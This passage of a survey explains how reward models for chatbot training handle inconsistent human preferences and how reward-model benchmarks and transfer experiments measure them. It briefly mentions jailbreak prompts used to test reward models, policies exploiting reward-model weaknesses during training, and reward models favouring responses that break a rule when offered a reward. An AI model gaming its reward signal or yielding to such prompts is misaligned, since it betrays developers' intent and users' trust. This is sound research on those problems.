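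Most of Tversky's eight participants showed the predicted pattern over 20 repetitions of each pair. But he had picked those eight out of 18 because they had shown signs of it in a preliminary session. When Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed his data in 1985, they found that random variation could explain the circular preferences of all but one participant. Researchers still dispute how often individuals really have circular preferences. The experiments suggest expecting them in choices that trade off several qualities, as comparisons of chatbot replies often do.

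A group's majority preferences can be circular even if every member is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly explains circular choices by language models as a mixture of several coherent rankings.

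Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can reproduce all the majority choices only if they contain no circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. They also prove that, with three or more raters, a circle becomes nearly certain as the number of responses grows. The second proof assumes that people draw their rankings at random from a certain family of distributions. Raters who all prefer correct answers to wrong ones agree much more than this assumption implies, so the theorem doesn't show that circles are common in practice. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, give a statistical method for finding circles in real comparisons.

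### Wording and the other options

Ghafouri and colleagues measured the effect of wording using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of the 281 cases where one person rated both versions, and by 15 points or less in 70.8%. One person gave 100 to one wording of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another. This evidence is limited to three pairs, and the researchers themselves decided which requests were equivalent.

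The order of responses on the screen may matter less. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two responses before choosing one, and found no bias towards the first or the second. People who went back and forth between the responses at least twice disagreed with other raters more often, which suggests that they found the choice difficult.

A person's choice between two options can also depend on what other options are available. In 1982 the marketing researchers Huber, Payne and Puto showed that people choose a product more often when a third option is added that is clearly worse than that product but not clearly worse than its competitor. The same effect might influence labellers who rank four to nine responses at a time, as InstructGPT's did.

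### What the Bradley-Terry model does with disagreement

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a general account of what happens when something affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. They call it *hidden context*. It may be the identity of the rater, the instructions the rater was following, or a momentary lapse of attention. Their theorem covers unlimited data, pairs sampled evenly, and a model free to give any response any score. Under these conditions, the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their average win rate:

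$$\text{average win rate of } A = \text{the mean, over the other responses } B, \text{ of } P(A \succ B).$$

This is equivalent to the *Borda count*, an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives candidates points for each rival they beat on each ballot.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the learned scores rank responses by their average win rates in the data. Each comparison pushes two scores apart or together, and training ends when the pushes on every response balance. At that point, the average win rate that the model predicts for each response equals its average win rate in the data. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores and the win rates in the data must follow the same order.

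Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The fitted scores rank B first, 0.31 points above A, although 60% of people prefer A to B. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. If a policy starts out equally likely to give either answer, training it on these scores with a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ would make it about 21 times as likely to give B as A.

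If the developer drops C from the comparisons, A comes first by 0.41 points. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on how often people saw C, which nobody ranks first. If the developer draws pairs at random from a policy's responses, B leads whenever C makes up more than a fifth of the draws. Training then tends to make C rare, and fresh comparisons from the new policy would put A first, though nobody's preferences have changed. A reward model can therefore generalise badly in this way however much data it is trained on.

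Scores can also change substantially when slight variations of an existing answer are added, as Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. In the example, adding three paraphrases of A would move A ahead of B, because C would then be only one answer in six. Language models often produce many versions of one answer, so the number of versions in a dataset may reflect the policy more than people's preferences.

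Win rates also don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions, most of whom come from high-income families and don't want to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for poorer students. Suppose the information annoys 80% of students by 1 point and benefits the rest by 20 points. Its average benefit is 3.2 points, but 80% of comparisons go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

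No method can reliably correct for hidden context using choices alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can fail to reveal which response is best on average. Procaccia and colleagues show that a method's scores can be arbitrarily far from the average even with only two people and two responses. But if hidden context only adds random variation of the same kind to every response, the Bradley-Terry ranking matches the ranking by average worth.

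It is debatable whether the Borda count is a bad rule for real disagreement. It favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. In the example, nobody ranks B last, while 40% of people rank A last. Critics object that the rule rewards blandness, according to Halpern and colleagues.

The rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. The 60% who like A best could pretend to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average win rate from 70% to 40% and put A first.

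Many developers apply a different rule without saying so. Halpern and colleagues note that several prominent projects reduced the judgements on each pair to a majority vote before training. Training on these votes ranks responses by how many rivals they beat with a majority, so A would win in the example. Taking a majority vote therefore changes which answer the policy learns to give, even though it looks like a way to remove noise.

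### Filtering and weighting

The simplest remedy is to drop unreliable judgements. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgements because of failed attention checks and similar problems. It also tested models only on pairs where people had found one reply much better, because repeated judgements had shown that "slightly better" verdicts were unstable.

This gives cleaner labels but loses comparisons between responses of similar quality. The reward model has to make more of these comparisons as the policy improves, because the policy's responses become more alike in quality.

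Filtering out highly inconsistent raters can also change the majority verdict, as it did on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts in a study by Ghafouri and colleagues. When they split the raters at the median level of inconsistency, the more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on the 100-point scale. They conclude that inconsistency biases ratings towards leniency, so averaging won't cancel it out.

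Another possible explanation is the scale's upper limit. Someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 will rarely rate two similar requests 15 points apart, and so will count as consistent. Filtering for consistency could then select people who find everything harmful. Nobody has yet shown that such filtering improves a reward model, which Ghafouri and colleagues call an open question. They also found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so developers can't easily use those traits to screen raters before hiring.

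Milder filtering may make little difference. In *What Proves You Wrong*, leaving out any one rater did not change how the human judgements ranked four language models.

Developers can weight the responses being compared, as well as the people judging them. Procaccia and colleagues give less weight to responses that closely resemble others in the dataset, and prove that near-copies then have little effect on the scores. In a small test on a single prompt, with language models in place of human raters, adding copies changed the standard scores significantly more than the weighted scores. The method needs a measure of similarity between responses, and a bad measure could class a crucial correction as a rewording.

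### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should predict a range of scores for each response, reflecting how much judgements of it vary. In one version, every response $a$ has an average score $\mu_a$ and a spread $\sigma_a$, and the chance that people choose $a$ over $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

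where $\Phi$ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. A second version gives each response a probability for each of several fixed score levels. The developer can then be cautious and rank responses by the low end of their range. A response with an average of 2 and a spread of 2 has a 1% chance of scoring below −2.7. One with an average of 1 and a spread of 0.3 has a 1% chance of scoring below 0.3, so a cautious developer prefers it.

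The researchers tested the method on a dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on the pooled data, without labels showing which aim applied to which pair. They then checked whether the models scored a harmful answer above a safe one when the prompt was a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

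| Reward model and training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Fixed score levels, both, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed score levels, both, ranked by lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious ranking, as predicting a range did not help by itself. The cautious ranking nearly halved the failures of the standard model on the same data, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. The conflict between the two aims was also visible in the models' scores. In this version, the responses themselves explained 0.63 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.53 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.41 for the mixture.

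The experiment tests only the reward model, so it doesn't show how a policy trained on the cautious scores would behave. Cautious scoring also penalises every divisive response, whatever the reason for the division. That is appropriate for harmful answers, but it would probably also lower the score of the Pell Grant information, since students' judgements of it differ so widely.

### Supplying the missing context

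The first two rows of the table suggest a more direct remedy, which is to train a separate model for each aim. The model trained only on helpfulness data was the most accurate about helpfulness, and the one trained only on harmlessness data almost always preferred the safe answer. A developer who records the aim behind each comparison can train both models and decide openly how to combine them. Similarly, a reward model for the admissions chatbot could take family income as an input and learn that the Pell Grant matters only to some students.

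The drawback is that someone has to collect the context during labelling and supply it again when the model is used. A chatbot may not know a student's income, and asking may be intrusive. Some context, such as a rater's private understanding of "helpful", goes unrecorded because nobody notices it. In that case, clearer instructions would help more than a better model.

### Models that allow circles

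A *preference model* in the narrow sense takes two responses together and predicts which one people will choose. It doesn't score each response separately, so it can represent circular preferences. It can also avoid the problem with answer C, because with enough data it learns what people choose between A and B regardless of the other responses in the dataset.

Without scores, a developer needs another definition of the best policy. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) treats the problem as a game between two policies, each trying to write responses that people prefer to the other's. The solution is a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time, which game theorists call a *Nash equilibrium*. If people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, all by the same margin, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors.

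This approach respects minorities, as its supporters say, but only in some cases. Liu and colleagues prove that, without a drift penalty, the policy varies its answers only when no response beats every other by a majority. In the 60/40 example, A beats both of the others, so the equilibrium policy would always answer A, even though 40% of people rank it last. The Borda count would choose the compromise.

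Munos and colleagues tested several versions on summaries of Reddit posts, with a large language model as the judge. The judge preferred the best version to ordinary RLHF 60% of the time, but several versions lost to RLHF, and one won only 15% of the time. The researchers say the experiment illustrates the method but doesn't establish that it is superior. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), which cites May's work as grounds for doubting a single ranking, develops another way to reach the equilibrium. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion models, which generate most AI images.

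Comparing responses in pairs is expensive. Ranking 100 responses takes 100 scores with a reward model but 4,950 comparisons with a preference model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid this by giving each response a short list of numbers instead of one. With two numbers, $(u_i, v_i)$, the log-odds of choosing response $i$ over response $j$ are

$$s(i \succ j) = u_i v_j - v_i u_j.$$

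If $v$ is 1 for every response, this reduces to $u_i - u_j$, the Bradley-Terry model. But if the number pairs for three responses are arrows of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart, the first response beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with a log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues built circular data by judging different pairs on different criteria, such as honesty for one pair and helpfulness for another. Their model predicted 100% of the choices, and Bradley-Terry models predicted between 50% and 63%. Any single ranking gets at most two of the three choices in a circle right, or 67%, so three of the four Bradley-Terry models came close to the best that a ranking can do, although Zhang and colleagues liken the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing. Since they made the circles themselves, the test shows that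 their model can represent circular preferences but doesn't show whether people's actual judgements require such a model.

The results on ordinary data are less impressive. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the new model raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% when built on a small language model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% when built on a larger one. Zhang and colleagues then used both kinds of reward model to train policies and had GPT-4-turbo compare the policies' responses with its own. The new model's policies won more often, but they wrote longer responses. After a correction for length, they did worse in 10 of 12 matched comparisons. If circles were common and important in ordinary preference data, a model that can represent them should have had a clearer advantage.

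### Models fitted to a person or group

A developer can also predict each person's choices separately instead of looking for one ranking. Few people will label thousands of pairs, so the model has to use what it learned about others. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) learns a small number of typical preference profiles from everyone's data and treats each person as a weighted mixture of them. For a new person, the model keeps the profiles fixed and estimates only the weights.

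Given ten labels from each new person, PAL correctly predicted 91.6% of their choices between summaries, compared with 55.4% for an ordinary model. An earlier personalised method predicted 91% of choices for people in its training data but only 55% for new people, so what it had learned about individuals did not transfer.

The test was easy because the labels came from two artificial groups, one that always preferred the longer summary and one that always preferred the shorter. A single comparison is enough to tell which group someone belongs to. On a large dataset of real choices between images, PAL's advantage over the best earlier model was about 2.5%, but this did not test how well it adapts to new people.

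With *in-context* adaptation, the model reads a few of a new person's past choices as part of its input and predicts the next one, without any fitting for that person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proves that a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models, will mispredict some new people however many choices it reads. The paper proposes adding response times, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. In a standard model of decision-making, dividing the average choice (with each choice coded as +1 or −1) by the average response time gives a quantity proportional to the strength of the preference.

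Sun and colleagues tested whether response times help a small language model predict people's choices from 16 earlier ones, using 42 people's choices between pairs of foods. For a new group of people, adding response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. For people like those in the training data, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 71.0%. Response times therefore reduced the gap between the two groups from 4.4 to 0.5 percentage points.

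The proof covers only a network with a single, simplified layer, so it doesn't support the paper's broader claim that adaptation from choices alone is fundamentally impossible. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which the paper assumes, how often a person chooses one option over another reveals how strongly they prefer it, and a more capable network could in principle use that information.

Response times may also work less well for text than for food, because a long answer takes longer to read whatever the reader thinks of it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that reliable response times may be hard to collect.

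Even with personal models, someone still has to decide whose preferences count when one policy serves everybody. Personal models also make it easier for a system to tell each person what they already like to hear.

### Noise or information

Averaging is easiest to justify when people share a goal and differ mainly in attention or skill. If three raters check which of two summaries contains a factual error and one misses it, that rater's vote is a mistake. *LLMAdBench* also found that averages are reproducible, and a single score takes few resources to train and use. Ghafouri and colleagues, who criticise current practice, accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences.

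Halpern and colleagues argue for keeping disagreement because, when people want different things, training a reward model becomes a way of making a collective decision, and treating the minority as noise conceals that decision. The Pell Grant example supports their argument, as does the fact that a majority vote and an average win rate pick different winners from the same data.

Ghafouri and colleagues object to both positions. A method that represents every rater's view will also represent views that a rater made up on the spot and would not repeat next week. They think developers should find out which judgements are stable before deciding how to combine them. The usual reply is that repeated labelling costs too much, or that richer statistical models can account for the instability.

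Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, surveyed 95 papers and concluded that it was unclear how to collect and use feedback on highly subjective matters without bias. The main gap is in the data, because few datasets record the same person answering the same question twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items. Repeating 500 pairs in a dataset the size of the one Stiennon and colleagues released would raise labelling costs by less than 1%.

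## What standard benchmarks of reward models measure

Developers usually compare reward models on public benchmarks, most of which avoid disagreement between people by using questions with an agreed answer. Later benchmarks followed the design of *RewardBench*, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024. Each item has a prompt, a good response and a bad one, and the reward model earns a point if it scores the good response higher. Many items have a checkable reason for the preference, such as a bug in one of two programs.

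### How an item works

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts come from people's conversations with chatbots and had not appeared in earlier tests. In five of the domains, each item has one correct response and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to score the correct one highest. Guessing therefore gives 25% accuracy, compared with 50% when there are only two responses.

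One item is a question about what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct response describes a triangle with only acute angles and three sides of different lengths. The three wrong responses describe the triangle as obtuse.

The table shows the domains and two models' scores. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is a conventional reward model. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general-purpose Google model from 2025, which the researchers prompted to act as a judge.

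| Domain | Prompts | What a correct response does | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | 84.6% | 75.5% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3% | 61.9% |
| Maths | 183 | Reaches the right answer | 77.6% | 89.8% |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses or complies as the guidelines require | 96.7% | 88.1% |
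| Focus | 495 | Answers the question that the user asked | 98.4% | 80.5% |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several right answers | 81.2% | 81.1% |
| Average | | | 84.1% | 79.5% |

The overall score is a plain average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

The Ties domain tests whether a reward model treats equally good answers alike. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. A reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and it earns further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose it gives red 5.0, green 4.0 and brown 3.5. The order is correct, but green is 0.5 points above brown and 1.0 below red. Training a policy on these scores would reward a switch from green to red more than a switch from brown to green.

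Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench, but some of this drop may come from the format, in which models must pick the correct response from four instead of two. A reward model that ranks the correct response above a wrong one in 90% of pairs will pick the correct response out of four between 70% and 90% of the time, depending on whether its errors are spread over many items or concentrated in a few. The two benchmarks also rank reward models similarly. Their scores had a correlation of 0.97 across 17 models that Malik and colleagues trained, although the figure is this high partly because three of the models were deliberately poor.

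### Scores in 2026

The 84.1% in the table is the highest average in the 2026 revision of the RewardBench 2 paper. Precise instruction following was the hardest domain for nearly all the leading models, and many scored below 50% on it. Older benchmarks leave less room for improvement. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists several generative reward models with only 7 billion parameters that score about 92% on the safety, maths and code items of the first RewardBench.

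Progress has been fastest on *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of subtle errors. The same language model wrote both the correct and the wrong response in most pairs, so that a reward model couldn't succeed by favouring a stronger model's writing. One wrong response differs from the correct one only in saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum "entanglement" instead of "superposition". A reward model gave the correct version 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47.

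Each hard comparison in the benchmark pairs a plainer correct response with a longer or better formatted wrong one. In 2024, the reward model with the best overall average got 46.6% of these right, which is worse than guessing. By September 2026, a Skywork-Reward-V2 model had reached 93.5% on the hard comparisons and 96.0% overall, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

Other benchmarks apply the format to new kinds of task. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) uses long research reports. Some of its items require the reward model to put four reports in exactly the right order, which guessing achieves 4% of the time. One 7-billion-parameter reward model chose correctly in 61% of pairs but ordered only 24% of the sets of four correctly.

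### Prompts that ask for different things

All these benchmarks assume that one response is best for everyone who sends the prompt. A reward model can therefore do well with a fixed standard of quality, even if it takes little account of what a particular user wants. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark on which such a standard does not help.

The 1,097 starting tasks covered chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each task, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, conciseness, technical level, objectivity and structure. A language model then read all four and wrote four new prompts, each best answered by a different response. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, which suits the short, formal response. Another asks for an explanation to use with teenagers at a community safety workshop, which suits the casual,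 wordy one.

Each response is correct for one prompt and wrong for the other three. A reward model that always ranked the four responses in the same order would score 25%, however sensible that order was. Zhou and Li also wrote two paraphrases of each prompt to check whether a reward model's ranking stays the same when only the wording changes.

The best score among the 24 model configurations tested was 49.27%, from Qwen3-235B, a large language model prompted to rank all four responses at once. It gave the same ranking for all three wordings of a prompt only 16% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a much smaller conventional reward model, scored 49.16% and gave the same ranking 58% of the time. It scores 78.4% on RewardBench 2. Guessing gives 25% on both benchmarks.

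This gap suggests that current reward models are much better at recognising a good answer than at judging which good answer suits a request. However, some of RMGAP's items may be ambiguous. Language models wrote the prompts and did most of the checking, and the researchers inspected a random 20% by hand. If two responses suit a prompt about equally well, a reward model that prefers the one scored as wrong has made only a small mistake.

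RMGAP also tests only preferences that the prompt conveys. Zhou and Li acknowledge that their five dimensions leave out cultural context and personal background, and that they did not test whether a high score leads to a better policy.

RM-Bench and RMGAP give opposite results on which design of reward model works better. On RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues found that implicit reward models were 2 to 5 points more accurate than separate ones trained on the same data, for all four datasets. On RMGAP, Zhou and Li compared two models from the Tulu 3 family, and the separate reward model chose correctly in 62.7% of pairs and the implicit one in 55.4%.

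### Whether a high score predicts usefulness

A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts well how it will perform in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to select the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the responses it selected was 0.87.

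The responses came from a fairly weak policy, a version of Tulu 3 8B without preference training. With stronger policies, the choice of reward model made less difference because so many of the responses were correct. The correlation of 0.87 therefore applies when many of the responses are bad.

Reinforcement learning gave a very different result. Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train the same Tulu policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. The table shows four of them. Its last two columns come from different sets of tests, so figures are comparable only within a column.

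| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after reinforcement learning | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 49.8 | 60.2 | 48.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork | 66.7 | 57.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 54.5 | 56.4 |

Of the four reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score was the best at choosing among 16 responses but hardly improved the policy. The model with the lowest score was the worst at choosing but improved the policy by six points.

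How well a policy performed after training depended on how closely the reward model matched the policy and its training prompts. Nine reward models came from the Tulu family and had learned from comparisons on prompts like those used in reinforcement learning. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies they trained all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Reward models that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produced much worse policies, and changing the strength of the drift penalty didn't close the gap.

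Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct count as different "families" here, even though both began as the same base model and differ only in their later training. The experiment doesn't establish why this difference matters so much. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own family, but they didn't show that this causes the gap. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the high-scoring model itself.

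Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had already found that high scores could be misleading. Their paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations and checked it against the judgements of real users. They had nine reward models that did well on the first RewardBench score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. They turned each model's scores into a set of comparisons, then used direct preference optimisation to tune a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each set.

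Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous chatbots, cast 12,190 votes on the nine policies. The best was rated 44 points above the worst, which means it would win about 56% of votes between the two. Four were rated slightly below the model they had started from, though by less than the margin of error. Higher scores on the first RewardBench went with lower ratings from users.

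That negative correlation is weak evidence that a higher score makes a reward model worse. Frick and colleagues chose only reward models near the top, so the scores differed little, and with only nine cases, chance could have had a large effect on the result. The correlation is better evidence that small differences near the top of a leaderboard are a poor basis for choosing a reward model.

Frick and colleagues found that the share of past Chatbot Arena votes a reward model predicts correctly was a better predictor of the users' ratings. The correlation was 0.77, and rose to 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories of prompt. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category during training. But they compared many measures on the same nine policies, so the best one will look better than it is. Some of the researchers had helped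 to build the two reward models that came first, although the voters didn't know which model was which.

Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and how well policies perform after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.21 for the first RewardBench. These figures come from only four reward models, and a correlation of 0.55 would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

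Benchmarks are more reliable for ruling out bad reward models than for ranking the rest. Malik and colleagues deliberately reversed preferences in the training data of three reward models. The worst scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2, and training on it lowered the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0. Among the other 14 reward models, their figures give a correlation of about −0.7 between benchmark score and the trained policy's performance, mainly because the high scorers included the mismatched Llama models. This fits the theoretical result that accuracy alone doesn't determine how well a reward model trains a policy.

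### Agreed answers and public items

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues chose questions with right and wrong answers to avoid making one group's preferences the standard for everyone. They also left requests about subjective matters out of the safety domain. As a result, the benchmark mostly measures whether a reward model notices errors. It provides much less information about whether the model can predict which of two accurate summaries a reader would prefer, although that is a typical task preference.

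Reward models can be good at the first task and mediocre at the second. The Llama-based reward model in the table above scored 88.9% on the first RewardBench but predicted only 63.2% of the votes cast by 6,120 people in Preference Proxy Evaluations. Part of that gap is unavoidable because voters disagree with each other. The design of newer judges also reflects the emphasis on correctness. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let a language model run code and consult reference answers before it judges, and report that it beats ordinary language-model judges on reward benchmarks.

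A benchmark with one right answer also can't measure how well a reward model represents disagreement. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) argue that people's judgements of a response can cluster around several different values, and they built a reward model that predicts the whole distribution. Standard benchmarks could test only how well the model picked the right response, so the researchers had to use repeated human annotations to check whether its distributions matched real disagreement.

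Public benchmarks also become less informative as developers train on their items or tune models to score well on them. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own. They suggest that the other developers may have tuned their models to the first version. Frick and colleagues call leakage "a very real possibility" for their own benchmark, but note that they can replace old votes with new ones from Chatbot Arena.

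A benchmark score is less informative when developers have used some of the benchmark's public items to improve a model, even if they test it on different items. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes a judge whose developers used 500 items from RewardBench 2 to improve it and the remaining 1,263 to test it, leaving out the Ties domain. The test items were new to the judge, but they came from the same five domains and were built the same way. A good result on them is evidence that the judge generalises to new prompts, but not to new kinds of task.

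## Experiments that train on one kind of task and test on another

Benchmarks do not control what reward models learned from, as Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, so benchmark scores don't show how far a model has generalised. In a controlled experiment, the researcher trains a reward model on one dataset, tests it on another, and knows how the two differ.

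### Between distant subjects

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran an early systematic test in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They built 69 distribution shifts, each with one dataset for training and another for testing, and trained reward models to pick which of two responses follows an instruction better. Some shifts change the subject, while others change the difficulty, the language, the quality of the responses or the form of the task, for example from answering maths questions to writing them.

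Most of these changes did surprisingly little harm. A reward model built on LLaMA-30B, a language model from 2023, and trained only on answers to Python programming problems picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. Transfer from ordinary Python to a version with altered rules was even better.

A raw accuracy of 84% is hard to interpret without knowing what the model could have achieved. Clymer and colleagues therefore divide it by a ceiling, which they estimate by training the same model on up to 650 examples from the target task. They call the result *elicitation*:

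$$\text{El} = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad \text{DE} = \frac{S - Z}{T}.$$

Here $S$ is accuracy on the target task after training on the source task, and $T$ is the ceiling. The second measure, *differential elicitation*, subtracts $Z$ from $S$ before dividing by $T$. $Z$ is the accuracy of a baseline without preference training, which picks whichever response is more predictable under the original language model. If $S$ is 60%, $T$ is 80% and $Z$ is 50%, elicitation is 0.75 and differential elicitation is 0.125. Differential elicitation makes it clearer that the training added little, because tossing a coin would already give an elicitation of 0.625.

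For Python to US history, elicitation was 87%, which implies a ceiling of about 97%. The ceiling is only an estimate. Training on target examples may teach the model new skills or let it exploit a pattern found only in the target data, and either would make $T$ too high.

Other shifts tested whether the reward models had learned to judge instruction-following. In one, the prompt told the responder to obey a rule but mentioned a reward, such as $100, for breaking it. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the disobedient response. They also preferred accurate answers when the prompt asked for wrong ones. In both cases, the preferred response is closer to what usually appears in internet text.

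Averaged over all the shifts, the LLaMA-30B reward models chose the response that followed the instruction 66% of the time, but agreed with the predictability baseline 70% of the time. Predictability, or something correlated with it, is one of several shortcuts that reward models learn. Larger models did better on changes of subject and difficulty, but on average did no better on the shifts designed to expose such shortcuts.

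Clymer and colleagues collected 15 difficult shifts into a benchmark and tested seven training methods on it. The best, Mass Mean Shift, looks for a direction in the model's internal representations that separates good responses from bad ones. Its differential elicitation was 12%, out of a possible 48%, compared with 4% for ordinary fine-tuning. Even so, it scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts. Ordinary fine-tuning was more accurate when the training and test data matched (94% against 86%), so selecting a method by in-distribution accuracy would have meant choosing the wrong one.

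The researchers chose the 15 shifts partly because ordinary fine-tuning did badly on them, so 6 out of 15 is not an estimate of how often transfer fails. The result does show that a reward model can transfer well from Python to history without having learned the rule its developers intended. Differences in taste cannot explain most of these failures, because nearly all the test pairs paired a clearly good response with a clearly bad one.

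A newer experiment found much weaker transfer to ordinary conversation. Su and colleagues trained generative reward models on three specialist domains and tested them on chat. Accuracy was 59.4% before training, 61.0% after training with their method, and 58.1% after reinforcement learning on a mixture of the same domains.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

Transfer from easy tasks to hard ones would be especially useful because people judge easy tasks more reliably. In GENIES, a reward model trained on easy visual puzzles got about 75% of much harder ones right.

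Such transfer is useful in mathematics because a reward model can score a solution to a problem that nobody has solved, while a program that checks final answers needs the correct answer. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trains several kinds of reward model on easy problems and applies them to hard ones. One kind learns to predict whether the final answer is right, another whether each step is right, and a third learns from both kinds of label. According to a summary in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025), reward models generalised from easy to hard problems better than models trained to imitate solutions.

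Studies of language models that answer questions, rather than judge answers, have reached different conclusions about how much training on easy questions helps with hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that training on easy questions recovers 70–100% of the benefit of training on hard ones. If a model gets 40% of hard questions right without training and 60% after training on hard questions, training on easy questions would bring it to between 54% and 60%. The benefit may shrink when the gap in difficulty is large. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) finds that training on easy questions doesn't consistently help with hard ones, or the reverse, and that training on the hardest questions sometimes makes a model worse at easy ones.

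Part of the disagreement may come from how "hard" is defined, since the 2024 study found that several sensible measures of difficulty rank different questions as hardest. Both studies rely on questions with known answers, so neither tests tasks that are too hard for people to mark.

The results are worse when the hard task requires a different kind of judgement. Wu and Choudhury trained a reward model on human ratings of short fragments of student essays, such as a thesis or a rebuttal, and then had it score whole essays. Its scores correlated with those of human markers at 0.52, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on whole essays. An essay's quality depends partly on how its parts fit together, which a fragment can't show.

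### Reward models trained on a weaker model's labels

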